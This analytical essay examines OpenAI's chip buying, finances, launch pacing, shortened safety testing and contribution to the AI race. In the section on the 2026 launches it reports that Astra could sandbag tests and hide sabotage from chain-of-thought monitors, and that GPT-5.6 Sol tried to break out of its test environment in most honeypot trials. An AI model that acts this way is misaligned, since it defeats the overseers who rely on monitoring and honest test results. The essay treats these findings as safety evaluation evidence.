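The argument takes the supply of chips as given. In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's chip production. The journalist Garrison Lovely responded in an essay, *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, arguing that someone who worries that too much hardware will make progress sudden should not be trying to produce more of it. In May, Sigal Samuel of Vox reported that the plan had also alarmed safety-minded employees at OpenAI, who wondered why Altman was in such a hurry to gather chips if he wanted to build AI as safely as possible.

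Altman answered publicly at the time that the world needed more chip factories, energy and data centres than anyone was planning, and that building them was crucial to economic competitiveness, but he did not mention the overhang.

A better reply would be that an overhang consists of *unused* compute. OpenAI has been short of chips ever since, and if it uses each one as soon as it arrives, no stock builds up, however many it buys. Its planned growth is also slower, in percentage terms, than its recent growth. The Information reported that OpenAI's capacity from Nvidia chips would rise from 0.23 gigawatts at the start of 2024 to about 2.4 at the end of 2025, or roughly threefold each year. Reaching the 30 gigawatts it plans for 2030 would then take growth of about two-thirds a year. AI models tend to improve with each multiplication of compute rather than with each fixed amount added, so by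 this measure the increases would be getting smaller.

That answers the charge of stockpiling, but the 2023 argument still doesn't hold. Altman wanted to avoid an overhang so that progress would be gradual, but buying more chips and using them immediately makes progress faster. The backup capacity is harder to defend even on the narrow definition, since it is unused by design. The discovery of a much more efficient way to train or run AI would create a further problem. With 30 gigawatts already installed, OpenAI could apply the discovery on an enormous scale within weeks, instead of the years it would take if the data centres still had to be built.

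OpenAI could also argue that the chips would exist whoever bought them. This argument was stronger in 2023, when OpenAI was a modest customer. It now accounts for nearly half of the $1.57 trillion in signed contracts on AIStockWire's list, although the list leaves out what companies such as Google build for themselves. Chip makers plan their factories around orders of this size, so OpenAI's orders help determine how many chips are made.

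In his 2023 essay, Altman described too much compute as a danger to everybody. By November 2025 he was weighing too much against too little purely as a business risk. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, such as confidence that society was adapting well to each new model, but he has not explained the change. His April 2026 principles still defend the gradual release of models but make no use of the compute overhang argument.

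### Where the contracts stood in late 2026

Oracle's part of the plan had made the most visible progress. In a statement on 20 November 2026, Oracle said that its campus at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI had trained Astra-6, was nearly complete. Shackelford, the next campus, had all its permits and would receive Nvidia's newest systems within weeks. Oracle also said that it had "secured all the funding" for the OpenAI contract after raising $20 billion that month. Dina (2026) noted in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that Oracle published the statement a minute after the stock market closed and declared in advance that any contrary reports would be wrong. Oracle needed investors to believe that the contract was funded because it did not expect its cash flow to turn positive until the second half of its 2028 financial year.

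Nvidia reduced its part, limiting how much it could lose while still supporting OpenAI. In early 2026 its $100 billion letter of intent became a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, according to Tech Times. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reported that Nvidia later restructured the Ohio guarantee to cover a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts and put $1.5 billion into SB Energy.

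OpenAI's $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon grew to $138 billion when the companies extended it in February 2026, and its $250 billion contract with Microsoft was still on AIStockWire's list in November. OpenAI also seems to have relied more on renting. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* (2026) connected the departure of its data-centre chief in August with a move from Stargate towards leasing cloud capacity. Renting lets OpenAI add compute without raising all the construction money itself, which helps explain why its planned spending could rise in July while its forecast cash losses through 2030 fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Stan points out that partners were financing much of the building.

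OpenAI's plans also depend on its partners being able to borrow, and the autumn fall in AI shares made borrowing harder. On 5 November the Nasdaq dropped about 5.5%, partly because investors feared that local opposition would delay data centres. CoreWeave had by then lost at least half its market value in a month, according to 字母榜's *风口浪尖的数据中心，开始放低姿态* (2026), a Chinese article on the industry's troubles. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record that day. A company in this position pays more to borrow and gets less for any new shares it sells, so it may be slower to deliver what it has promised.

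The midterm elections on 3 November added to the difficulty, because candidates who wanted limits on data centres did well. Texas elected a governor who had called for a pause on new projects until the state legislature set rules. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that such pauses could affect about 30% of the capacity that developers expected to add across the country in 2028. The Abilene and Shackelford campuses are probably far enough along to escape a pause, but later ones might not be.

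OpenAI responded to the vote two days later by promising to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need, use less power at peak times and protect other customers from the cost of cancelled projects (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). It also asked lawmakers to make some of these commitments compulsory for every AI company. Meanwhile, it was discussing whether to revise the capacity it expected in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

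Share prices fell again on 4 December, and this time OpenAI was part of the cause. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months and was about 20% below internal expectations. CoreWeave's shares lost 12% that day and Nvidia's 8%, although a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive also pushed prices down. Disappointing sales at OpenAI can therefore make it more expensive for the companies building its data centres to raise money, when OpenAI has less of its own to replace theirs.

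A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, against an expected cash loss of $45 billion for 2026. It also reportedly raised $11 billion from investors in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). A month later, however, it was struggling to complete a $20 billion round, even after lowering its target. It had made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the quarter to September (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

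If the July forecast of $278 billion in cash losses by 2030 still held, about $233 billion of those losses would come after 2026, roughly $100 billion more than OpenAI had. OpenAI could raise the difference from investors, perhaps by listing its shares in 2027 as planned, or it could cut or delay contracts, if their terms allow. Otherwise it would have to sell much more to its customers. According to the Journal's sources, those customers had not been increasing their spending, largely because OpenAI's newest model had not impressed them.

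## Product launches and the pressure to stay in front

OpenAI needs customers to pay for its compute, and it wins them by launching better models than its rivals offer. It also sees launches as a way to make AI safer. A single launch can therefore advance its safety strategy, bring in revenue and help keep it at the frontier, and outsiders often cannot tell which of these goals determined the launch date.

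### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's safety argument for launching is iterative deployment, which lets the company learn from each release and gives society time to adapt. OpenAI watches how people use and misuse each model, fixes what goes wrong, and applies the lessons to the next, somewhat more capable one. The public is supposed to learn too, and OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people joined the debate about AI more readily once they had used it themselves.

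In its March 2025 statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI said it used to imagine AGI as a sudden moment when systems that solved toy problems would become able to change the world. On that view, people could learn little about that moment from weaker systems, so it made sense to treat each system with more caution than its abilities seemed to deserve. The company now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, each similar enough to the last that lessons from one apply to the next. If so, OpenAI argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

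The lessons will not carry over if a model's abilities jump, or if it behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi called the statement strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company let some staff use a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole tasks. It then restored limited access and said the experience had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The episode is good evidence that real work exposes faults that tests miss, but because the use was internal, it doesn't show that a company has to sell a model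 to the public to find them. A public launch adds a far greater variety of users, including hostile ones. It also brings in subscriptions, data on what people want, and a reputation that attracts investors and staff.

When a model is not very dangerous and the company has finished testing it, waiting delays both the lessons and the revenue, so a company that wanted only to learn would choose the same launch date as one that wanted only to stay in front. In other circumstances their choices would differ:

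| Decision | A company that wants to learn safely | A company that wants to stay in front |
|---|---|---|
| When to launch | After finishing its tests and studying the last release | Before a rival's launch, or soon after it |
| Who gets access | A small, varied group at first | As many customers as its servers can handle |
| How often to launch | With time in between for people to adapt | Whenever it has an improvement to sell |
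| What to do after a serious failure | Withdraw the model and repair it | Repair it while customers keep using it |

Altman wrote in April 2026 that society and technology evolve together "and that requires time". Making four small releases a year instead of one large one makes each step easier to absorb, but it doesn't give people more time to adapt to the year's total progress.

Critics object that when companies learn by releasing products, the public is harmed by their mistakes. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that companies should keep products in the lab until they have fully tested them and made them safe. It also quotes a Microsoft executive who took the opposite view, saying that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab. He is probably right, but that leaves open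 how many known tests a company may skip.

Brundage, OpenAI's former policy head, criticized the March 2025 statement on different grounds. OpenAI had attributed its cautious release of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Brundage, who had worked on that release, replied that it was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He also objected to where the statement put the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that this subtly biases OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

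Altman later conceded part of Brundage's argument without naming him. He called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in hindsight, but said it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, so the caution was the start of that policy rather than an alternative to it. Brundage's point about the burden of proof matters more for judging launches. If the people who want to wait must prove that a model is dangerous, shorter testing makes a release easier to justify, because testers have less time to find that proof.

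### ChatGPT, November 2022

In mid-November 2022, an OpenAI executive told staff that they would release a free chatbot in two weeks. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduces an account by the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, who drew on current and former employees. OpenAI had spent the year on GPT-4 and planned to launch it in early 2023, along with a few chatbots. Some executives worried that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before then. They also thought that quickly releasing something older would bring feedback to help improve GPT-4. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot based on an improved GPT-3 and released it as ChatGPT thirteen days later. The Atlantic has since reported that the rumoured rival was Anthropic.

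Here, competitive pressure and safety were both reasons to launch on the same date. The safety case was reasonable because the underlying technology was two years old, and iterative deployment calls for releasing a weaker model to the public before a stronger one.

OpenAI was poorly prepared to learn from the launch. Willison (2023) quotes a report that many employees, including some in safety functions, did not realise it had happened. Staff who did know bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Willison (2025) repeats Brockman's remark to Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it". Leaders seem to have thought they were rushing out a small experiment. That makes the haste easier to excuse, but it also means nobody had weighed the risks of such a large launch.

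OpenAI declined to comment for Roose's article. Altman had announced ChatGPT as an early demo and "very much a research release", and soon warned people not to rely on it for anything important. In its 2025 statement, the company called the launch a "Rorschach test", in which people who expected sudden progress saw a setback for safety and people who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn. That description does not address the reported worry about rivals, and someone who expects gradual progress could still think two weeks' notice was too short.

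By early February 2023, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, OpenAI was introducing a $20 monthly subscription, and Microsoft had agreed to invest $10 billion in the company. From then on, OpenAI could lose a mass market to a rival with a better product.

### GPT-4o and Leike's resignation, May 2024

OpenAI had a new testing protocol for GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text. The protocol was meant to prevent catastrophic harm, such as help with bioweapons. In a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, three people said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through it. Before the tests began, OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*,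 OpenAI compressed the testing into one week.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, told the Post that the schedule had been squeezed but that a week was enough to complete the tests. Company spokesperson Lindsey Held acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but said OpenAI had not cut corners, according to Windows Central.

A week of testing may well have been enough for GPT-4o. OpenAI later rated the model's risk as low in most categories and medium in persuasion, and no catastrophe of the kind the tests are meant to detect followed. The order of events is more troubling than the length of the tests, because testing can influence a launch only if a bad result can move the date, and moving it becomes harder once leaders have announced it inside the company and planned the party. OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before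 Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that competition was a motive but does not prove it.

Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned that same week. They had led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Soon afterwards, Kahn (2024) cited sources familiar with the team's work in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reporting that the team had never received the fifth of OpenAI's compute that the company had publicly promised.

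Leike's complaint goes beyond rushed testing. Launches use chips, engineers and management attention, so a company could test every product for a year and still leave too little for research into longer-term dangers. This also weakens the claim that a safety team benefits from working at a frontier lab, since Leike's team worked at one and, if Kahn's sources are right, received less than it had been promised.

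Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Brockman then wrote that delaying a release was acceptable if a model took longer to meet the company's safety bar. Their response addressed the worry about launch dates better than the complaint about compute.

### DeepSeek and the shorter tests of 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. A week later Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive and that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor". He added that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward.

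No other public remark by an OpenAI leader ties release dates so plainly to a rival. Altman did not cite the technical leadership clause or say what being ahead was for. The release schedule may also have changed less than his remark suggested. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but he had promised it within a couple of weeks on 17 January, before R1 came out. In the same set of posts as his remark about releases, he said that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue its existing research plans.

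Stronger evidence of haste came in April. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers got six months with GPT-4, but that some now had less than a week with new models. One current tester called this reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

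The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two more complaints from the same report. The first was about fine-tuning, or extra training on specialised material. Testers can fine-tune a model on biology to find out how much it might help a determined attacker, but OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. The second was that testers often examined checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development, so the company might release a version that nobody had tested.

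TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR, an outside evaluator, also had "relatively little time" with o3, OpenAI's new flagship model, and less than it had with o1, the previous flagship.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness and automated tests had made the work more efficient. OpenAI said that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models and that no standard required fine-tuned testing.

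Comparing six months with a few days is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI spent much of GPT-4's six months making the model safer, not just measuring it, and newer models arrived more often. Automated tests save time, but they mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised four days after the Financial Times report and a day before o3 launched, acknowledges this limit. It supports automated tests as suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment", but also calls for periodic "deep dives", in which human experts check whether the automated results are right. The revised text suggests fine-tuning a model for tests mainly when outsiders will be able to do the same, for example because OpenAI is publishing the model's weights, the internal values that make it work. The omission the Financial Times described could therefore comply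 with these rules.

### When a rival releases a dangerous system

The revision of April 2025 also contained a provision about competitors. The Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model could open up a new route with no precedent. OpenAI normally requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model at either level. Under the provision, it may require less if another developer has produced or released such a system without comparable safeguards, on these conditions:

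- OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened.
- It judges that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The case for the provision rests on marginal risk, the harm that one more system adds to a world that already has others. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model without safeguards. If a rival already offers one, OpenAI's refusals prevent fewer attacks but still frustrate researchers and engineers with legitimate questions. Publishing the conditions in advance is also more honest than quietly lowering standards under pressure. And if OpenAI kept every safeguard while a careless rival took its customers, that rival would end up with more influence.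 The technical leadership clause uses the same reasoning, though OpenAI did not cite the clause. Anthropic's safety policy contained a similar provision in 2024.

The argument is much weaker for a model that causes harm by itself. If a rival's agent escapes from its developer, OpenAI's agent is no less likely to escape, and two uncontrolled agents are worse than one. Yet the provision covers every risk in the framework, including models that can improve themselves.

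Another problem arises when several labs follow the same rule. Suppose the careful labs protect their models at level 9 on some scale and a careless newcomer protects its model at level 3. OpenAI could go down to level 4, and the other careful labs could follow. Each might find that its own change adds little risk, but together they would have removed more than half of the protection that most users' models had. OpenAI wrote the fourth condition "to avoid a race to the bottom", and it does stop labs from going below the newcomer's level, but they can still settle just above it. OpenAI also judges the overall risk itself.

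Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on threats from advanced AI. Critics objected to the line "we may adjust our requirements" in OpenAI's announcement. The line sounds more permissive than the policy is when read alone, because OpenAI listed most of the conditions in the next sentence.

Critics paid less attention to another passage in the framework. When OpenAI's internal safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they are supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from what rivals have already released. This applies to ordinary decisions, and OpenAI does not have to announce when a rival's conduct has affected one. Competition could therefore lower OpenAI's standards without the company invoking the formal provision.

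In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation for managing its most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the document by August, so the provision may be changed or removed.

### The "code red" and the launches of 2026

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to strong reviews. In early December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising and shopping tools. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, a month after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the extra resources had helped but that the code red was not the reason the model came out that week.

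Her answer is credible, because labs work on a model for months before releasing it. The memo is better evidence of how OpenAI sets its priorities than of any cut in testing. The technical leadership clause would not have required an emergency, since OpenAI was clearly still at the cutting edge when Google moved ahead. Such emergencies are likely to recur. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, published that November, compared the race to musical chairs because the leader had changed so often.

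In 2026 the models became dangerous enough for the framework's stricter rules to apply. In February OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Astra showed signs of Critical hacking ability in August, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and launched the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

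OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what the company did in those weeks. In tests by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In one set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, it refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also built "honeypot" tests, which give a model a very hard task and a chance to cheat by breaking into the systems around it. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra did not try it in any.

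Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations received GPT-6 Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow within days. OpenAI limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. At least for the dangerous abilities, this was closer to the cautious column of the earlier table than any previous launch, but the wait between the first group and the mass market was very short for everything else.

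Astra had a worse result than Sol in one area. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly in a test without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes hide sabotage from them. OpenAI launched it anyway, saying that most of these findings came from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also said that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break security rules, and that it had added monitoring whenever customers' copies of Astra used tools, which required significant compute. The honeypot results support the claim about behaviour, because those tests recorded what Astra did as well as what it wrote, but OpenAI was relying more on monitoring for a model that was harder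 to monitor than Sol.

OpenAI's safety staffing was also disputed. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed.

In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate checks for three stages. Researchers first keep a new model in a closed environment. When staff begin to use it, researchers test its alignment and monitor it closely, and before public release they add protections against misuse. If OpenAI follows this outline, its staff will find more of a model's faults before customers do, and it will have less reason to launch a model to learn how it fails.

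## Whether OpenAI's bid to lead fed the race the Charter warned about

In 2018 OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge, and also that it feared a race without time for safety precautions. Its critics connect the two. They argue that the technical leadership clause gave OpenAI a safety reason for doing things that made its rivals hurry, so OpenAI helped to create the race it had warned about. This charge combines three claims:

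- OpenAI's actions, above all the launch of ChatGPT, made other developers move faster.
- OpenAI took those actions because of the clause, or because of the reasoning behind it.
- Without OpenAI, the race would have been slower or safer.

To argue that OpenAI's bid to lead fed the race, a critic needs to show that rivals sped up, that the Charter's leadership clause explains why OpenAI acted as it did, and that the race would have been slower without OpenAI. There is good evidence for the first claim and much less for the second. The third depends on a comparison with a world without OpenAI, which nobody can observe.

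### Google after ChatGPT

Google could have launched a chatbot before OpenAI. Its researchers had invented the transformer, and in 2021 it had demonstrated LaMDA, a chatbot which it kept testing in private. It held back partly because a chatbot's false answers could damage its search engine's reputation.

In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Fortune (2023) noted the following April that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had said he did not use the phrase himself but had not denied that it happened. By the end of January, Google had made an answer to ChatGPT a priority for one of its AI teams, according to a company memo that Fortune (2023) described in February. A Google spokesperson said the company was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

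Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of the response, had 100 days to build a rival, according to Wired, which interviewed her and more than 50 other current and former Google employees. She described the work as "like sprinting a marathon" and her instructions as "quality over speed, but fast", according to Quartz's summary of the Wired article. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An early demonstration contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

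The episode came up again that autumn, when the US Department of Justice took Google to court for monopolising internet search. The department argued that Google's hesitation about AI gave way to the "code red" once Microsoft's deal with OpenAI became public. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, described steadier work in the years before. "We were keeping it behind the covers, but were gradually developing it," he testified, according to Fortune (2023). The department wanted to show that Google moved only when pushed, while Google presumably wanted to look like a company with serious competitors.

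The two accounts are compatible. Google was already building the technology, and ChatGPT changed how soon it was willing to release it. OpenAI later faced similar pressure from Google. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it put the model into products with billions of users the same day. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with Google's position after ChatGPT's launch. Altman declared his own "code red" about two weeks after the Gemini 3 release.

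### Other rivals, and the money

Several companies launched or presented AI products within six weeks of each other in early 2023. Microsoft added an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine on 7 February, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "a race starts today". He told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Meta gave researchers its LLaMA models on 24 February. Anthropic opened its chatbot, Claude, to customers on 14 March, and China's Baidu presented Ernie Bot two days later.

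These dates are weaker evidence than Google's memo. A large model takes months to train, so most of these companies must have started before ChatGPT existed, and Meta would probably have published LLaMA anyway. OpenAI's launch more likely affected when they released their models and how cautiously.

Technology companies were also under financial pressure at the time. In January 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described a "sudden willingness to consider taking more reputational risk" in Silicon Valley and noted that it came as technology shares were falling. Google had just laid off 12,000 people. Companies in that position would have been looking for something new to show investors even without ChatGPT.

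Alphabet's capital spending was slower to respond. It was about $31 billion in 2022 and $32 billion in 2023, the year of the alarm, then rose to about $53 billion in 2024 and a planned $75 billion in 2025. The time needed to plan data centres could explain the delay, but by 2024 Google also had paying customers for its AI, so demand may explain some of the increase. OpenAI takes some credit for the competition, so the company and its critics largely agree that it contributed.

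### What part the clause played

OpenAI's executives reportedly said they launched ChatGPT when they did because they were worried that rivals would upstage them and because they wanted feedback. Neither reason refers to the Charter, and any technology company might reason the same way. Google and Microsoft competed just as hard without a comparable clause. OpenAI's lawyers did cite the clause to justify raising capital, but that was in 2025, long after the race had begun.

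Some critics think the clause fed the race less directly, by making people willing to help. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao argues that OpenAI's mission may have begun as sincere idealism but became a formula for gathering talent and money and building power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, told colleagues he feared that "we are rushing forward regardless and rationalizing our actions". If he was right, the safety argument came after the decision to hurry and helped people justify it.

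In April 2025, Kokotajlo and 11 other former employees submitted a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They wrote that people inside OpenAI had taken the Charter extremely seriously and treated its commitments as binding. One of them, Todor Markov, who had since joined Anthropic, called the Charter and mission "a facade" for manipulating staff and the public in a separate statement.

The clause's effect depends on which description is right. If OpenAI's leaders felt bound by the Charter, the clause could have shaped their decisions. If it was a facade, they would have competed just as hard without it, and it affected only the employees who believed it. Even then it could have sped up the race, because OpenAI needed excellent researchers and some of the best were worried about AI. An engineer who would have refused to help an ordinary company build AGI might agree to help one that said safety required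 it. This is the most plausible way the clause affected the race, although nobody has established how many people it persuaded.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a paper that the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh presented two months before OpenAI published its Charter, argued that talk about a race can also help to start one. It warned that people who believe they are in a race may neglect safety and cooperation, whether or not anyone is racing against them. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in April 2026 with a paper on technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues cite that paper to support their view that the race narrative has taken hold in America, and they quote Donald Trump and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, using it.

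OpenAI has contributed to that narrative, for example when it announced Stargate. But it adopted national rivalry as a reason after the Charter, so this criticism does not apply to the technical leadership clause.

### Labs founded to do better than the last

The clause's reasoning did spread in one easily traced way. Since 2015, several groups have each started a lab because they did not trust an existing one to build AI well.

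| Lab | Founded | By whom | What they distrusted | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and others | Google and its lab DeepMind | A nonprofit working for everyone's benefit |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff | OpenAI's direction | Safety research on frontier models |
| xAI | 2023 | Musk | OpenAI and Google | A "truth-seeking" AI |
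| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Sutskever and two others | Commercial pressure on AI labs | Superintelligence as its only product |

The founders of DeepMind, the first lab in this sequence, were also concerned about safety. One of them, Shane Legg, had been warning about the dangers of AI before he helped start the lab in 2010, and when Google bought it in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal.

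Anthropic has explained its position most fully. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it wrote that many of its most serious safety concerns might arise only in systems close to human ability, that it would be hard to make progress on them without access to such systems, and that some safety techniques work only on large models. Anthropic has since described its strategy as a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. This is very close to OpenAI's clause, although the 2023 statement rests more on what a lab can learn from frontier models, while OpenAI's clause is about being effective in general.

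Musk reasoned in a similar way about xAI. In March 2023, the month he registered the company, he signed an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful systems. That summer he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. Sutskever's company promised to advance AI as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to avoid the distraction of selling products along the way. Within a year investors valued it at $32 billion.

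Each founder may have been right about the previous lab, and a field with several careful developers could be safer than a field with only one, since they can check each other's claims. But the argument for joining gets weaker as more people act on it. The first safety-minded lab at the frontier gives governments and researchers a partner they would otherwise lack, while a fourth adds much less of that benefit and just as much competition for chips, staff and customers. The sequence is also discouraging for anyone relying on good intentions, because Anthropic's founders had worked at a lab with a charter about safety and still felt they had to leave.

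OpenAI provoked these competitors and also supplied one of them with expertise. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI and worked on GPT-3, so he brought to Anthropic both his concerns and a detailed knowledge of how to train large models.

Rivals also influenced OpenAI. The rumoured rival that helped to hurry ChatGPT out was reportedly Anthropic, which had a version of Claude working in the spring of 2022. Anthropic says it used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the field. If the reports are right, a lab founded to be more careful than OpenAI made OpenAI hurry even though the lab hadn't launched anything. Keeping a model private does little to slow a race if competitors know or suspect that it exists.

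### "Decoding Intentions"

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude became the subject of a dispute inside OpenAI. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, and two co-authors published "Decoding Intentions", a paper they wrote for her employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

The paper is about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. A promise costs nothing to make, so outsiders have little reason to believe it. Toner and her co-authors recommend looking for costly signals, meaning statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. They describe four kinds:

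- **Tying hands.** A company or government commits itself in public, so that breaking the promise would embarrass it.
- **Sunk costs.** It pays at the start, for example by building expensive testing facilities.
- **Installment costs.** It agrees to keep paying in future, for example by accepting continuing checks on its systems.
- **Reducible costs.** It pays at the start but can recover some of the money later, for example by investing in AI models that are easier to understand.

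One of their case studies compares OpenAI with Anthropic. They thought OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-4's dangers, published in March 2023 and well received by researchers, had largely failed as a signal of its commitment to safety because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT created a sense of urgency at the big technology companies, and some looked for ways to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. Google created a "green lane" to get products through more quickly. In their view, the result looked very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

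They acknowledged that OpenAI had an understandable reason for testing ChatGPT less, since its customers were already using the underlying model. But they wrote that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Anthropic had waited to release Claude until another company had a similarly capable product on the market.

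The "green lane" is the most useful evidence in the paper because it concerns safety reviews directly, while most of the other evidence concerns only speed. The comparison with Anthropic fairly describes what each company did, but only part of the effect. Anthropic sacrificed the chance to be first, yet its restraint did not prevent the rush, and rumours about Claude may have contributed to it. Anthropic also became less reluctant to lead. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which it said outperformed GPT-4 on common tests. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic still held back a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected partners in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities.

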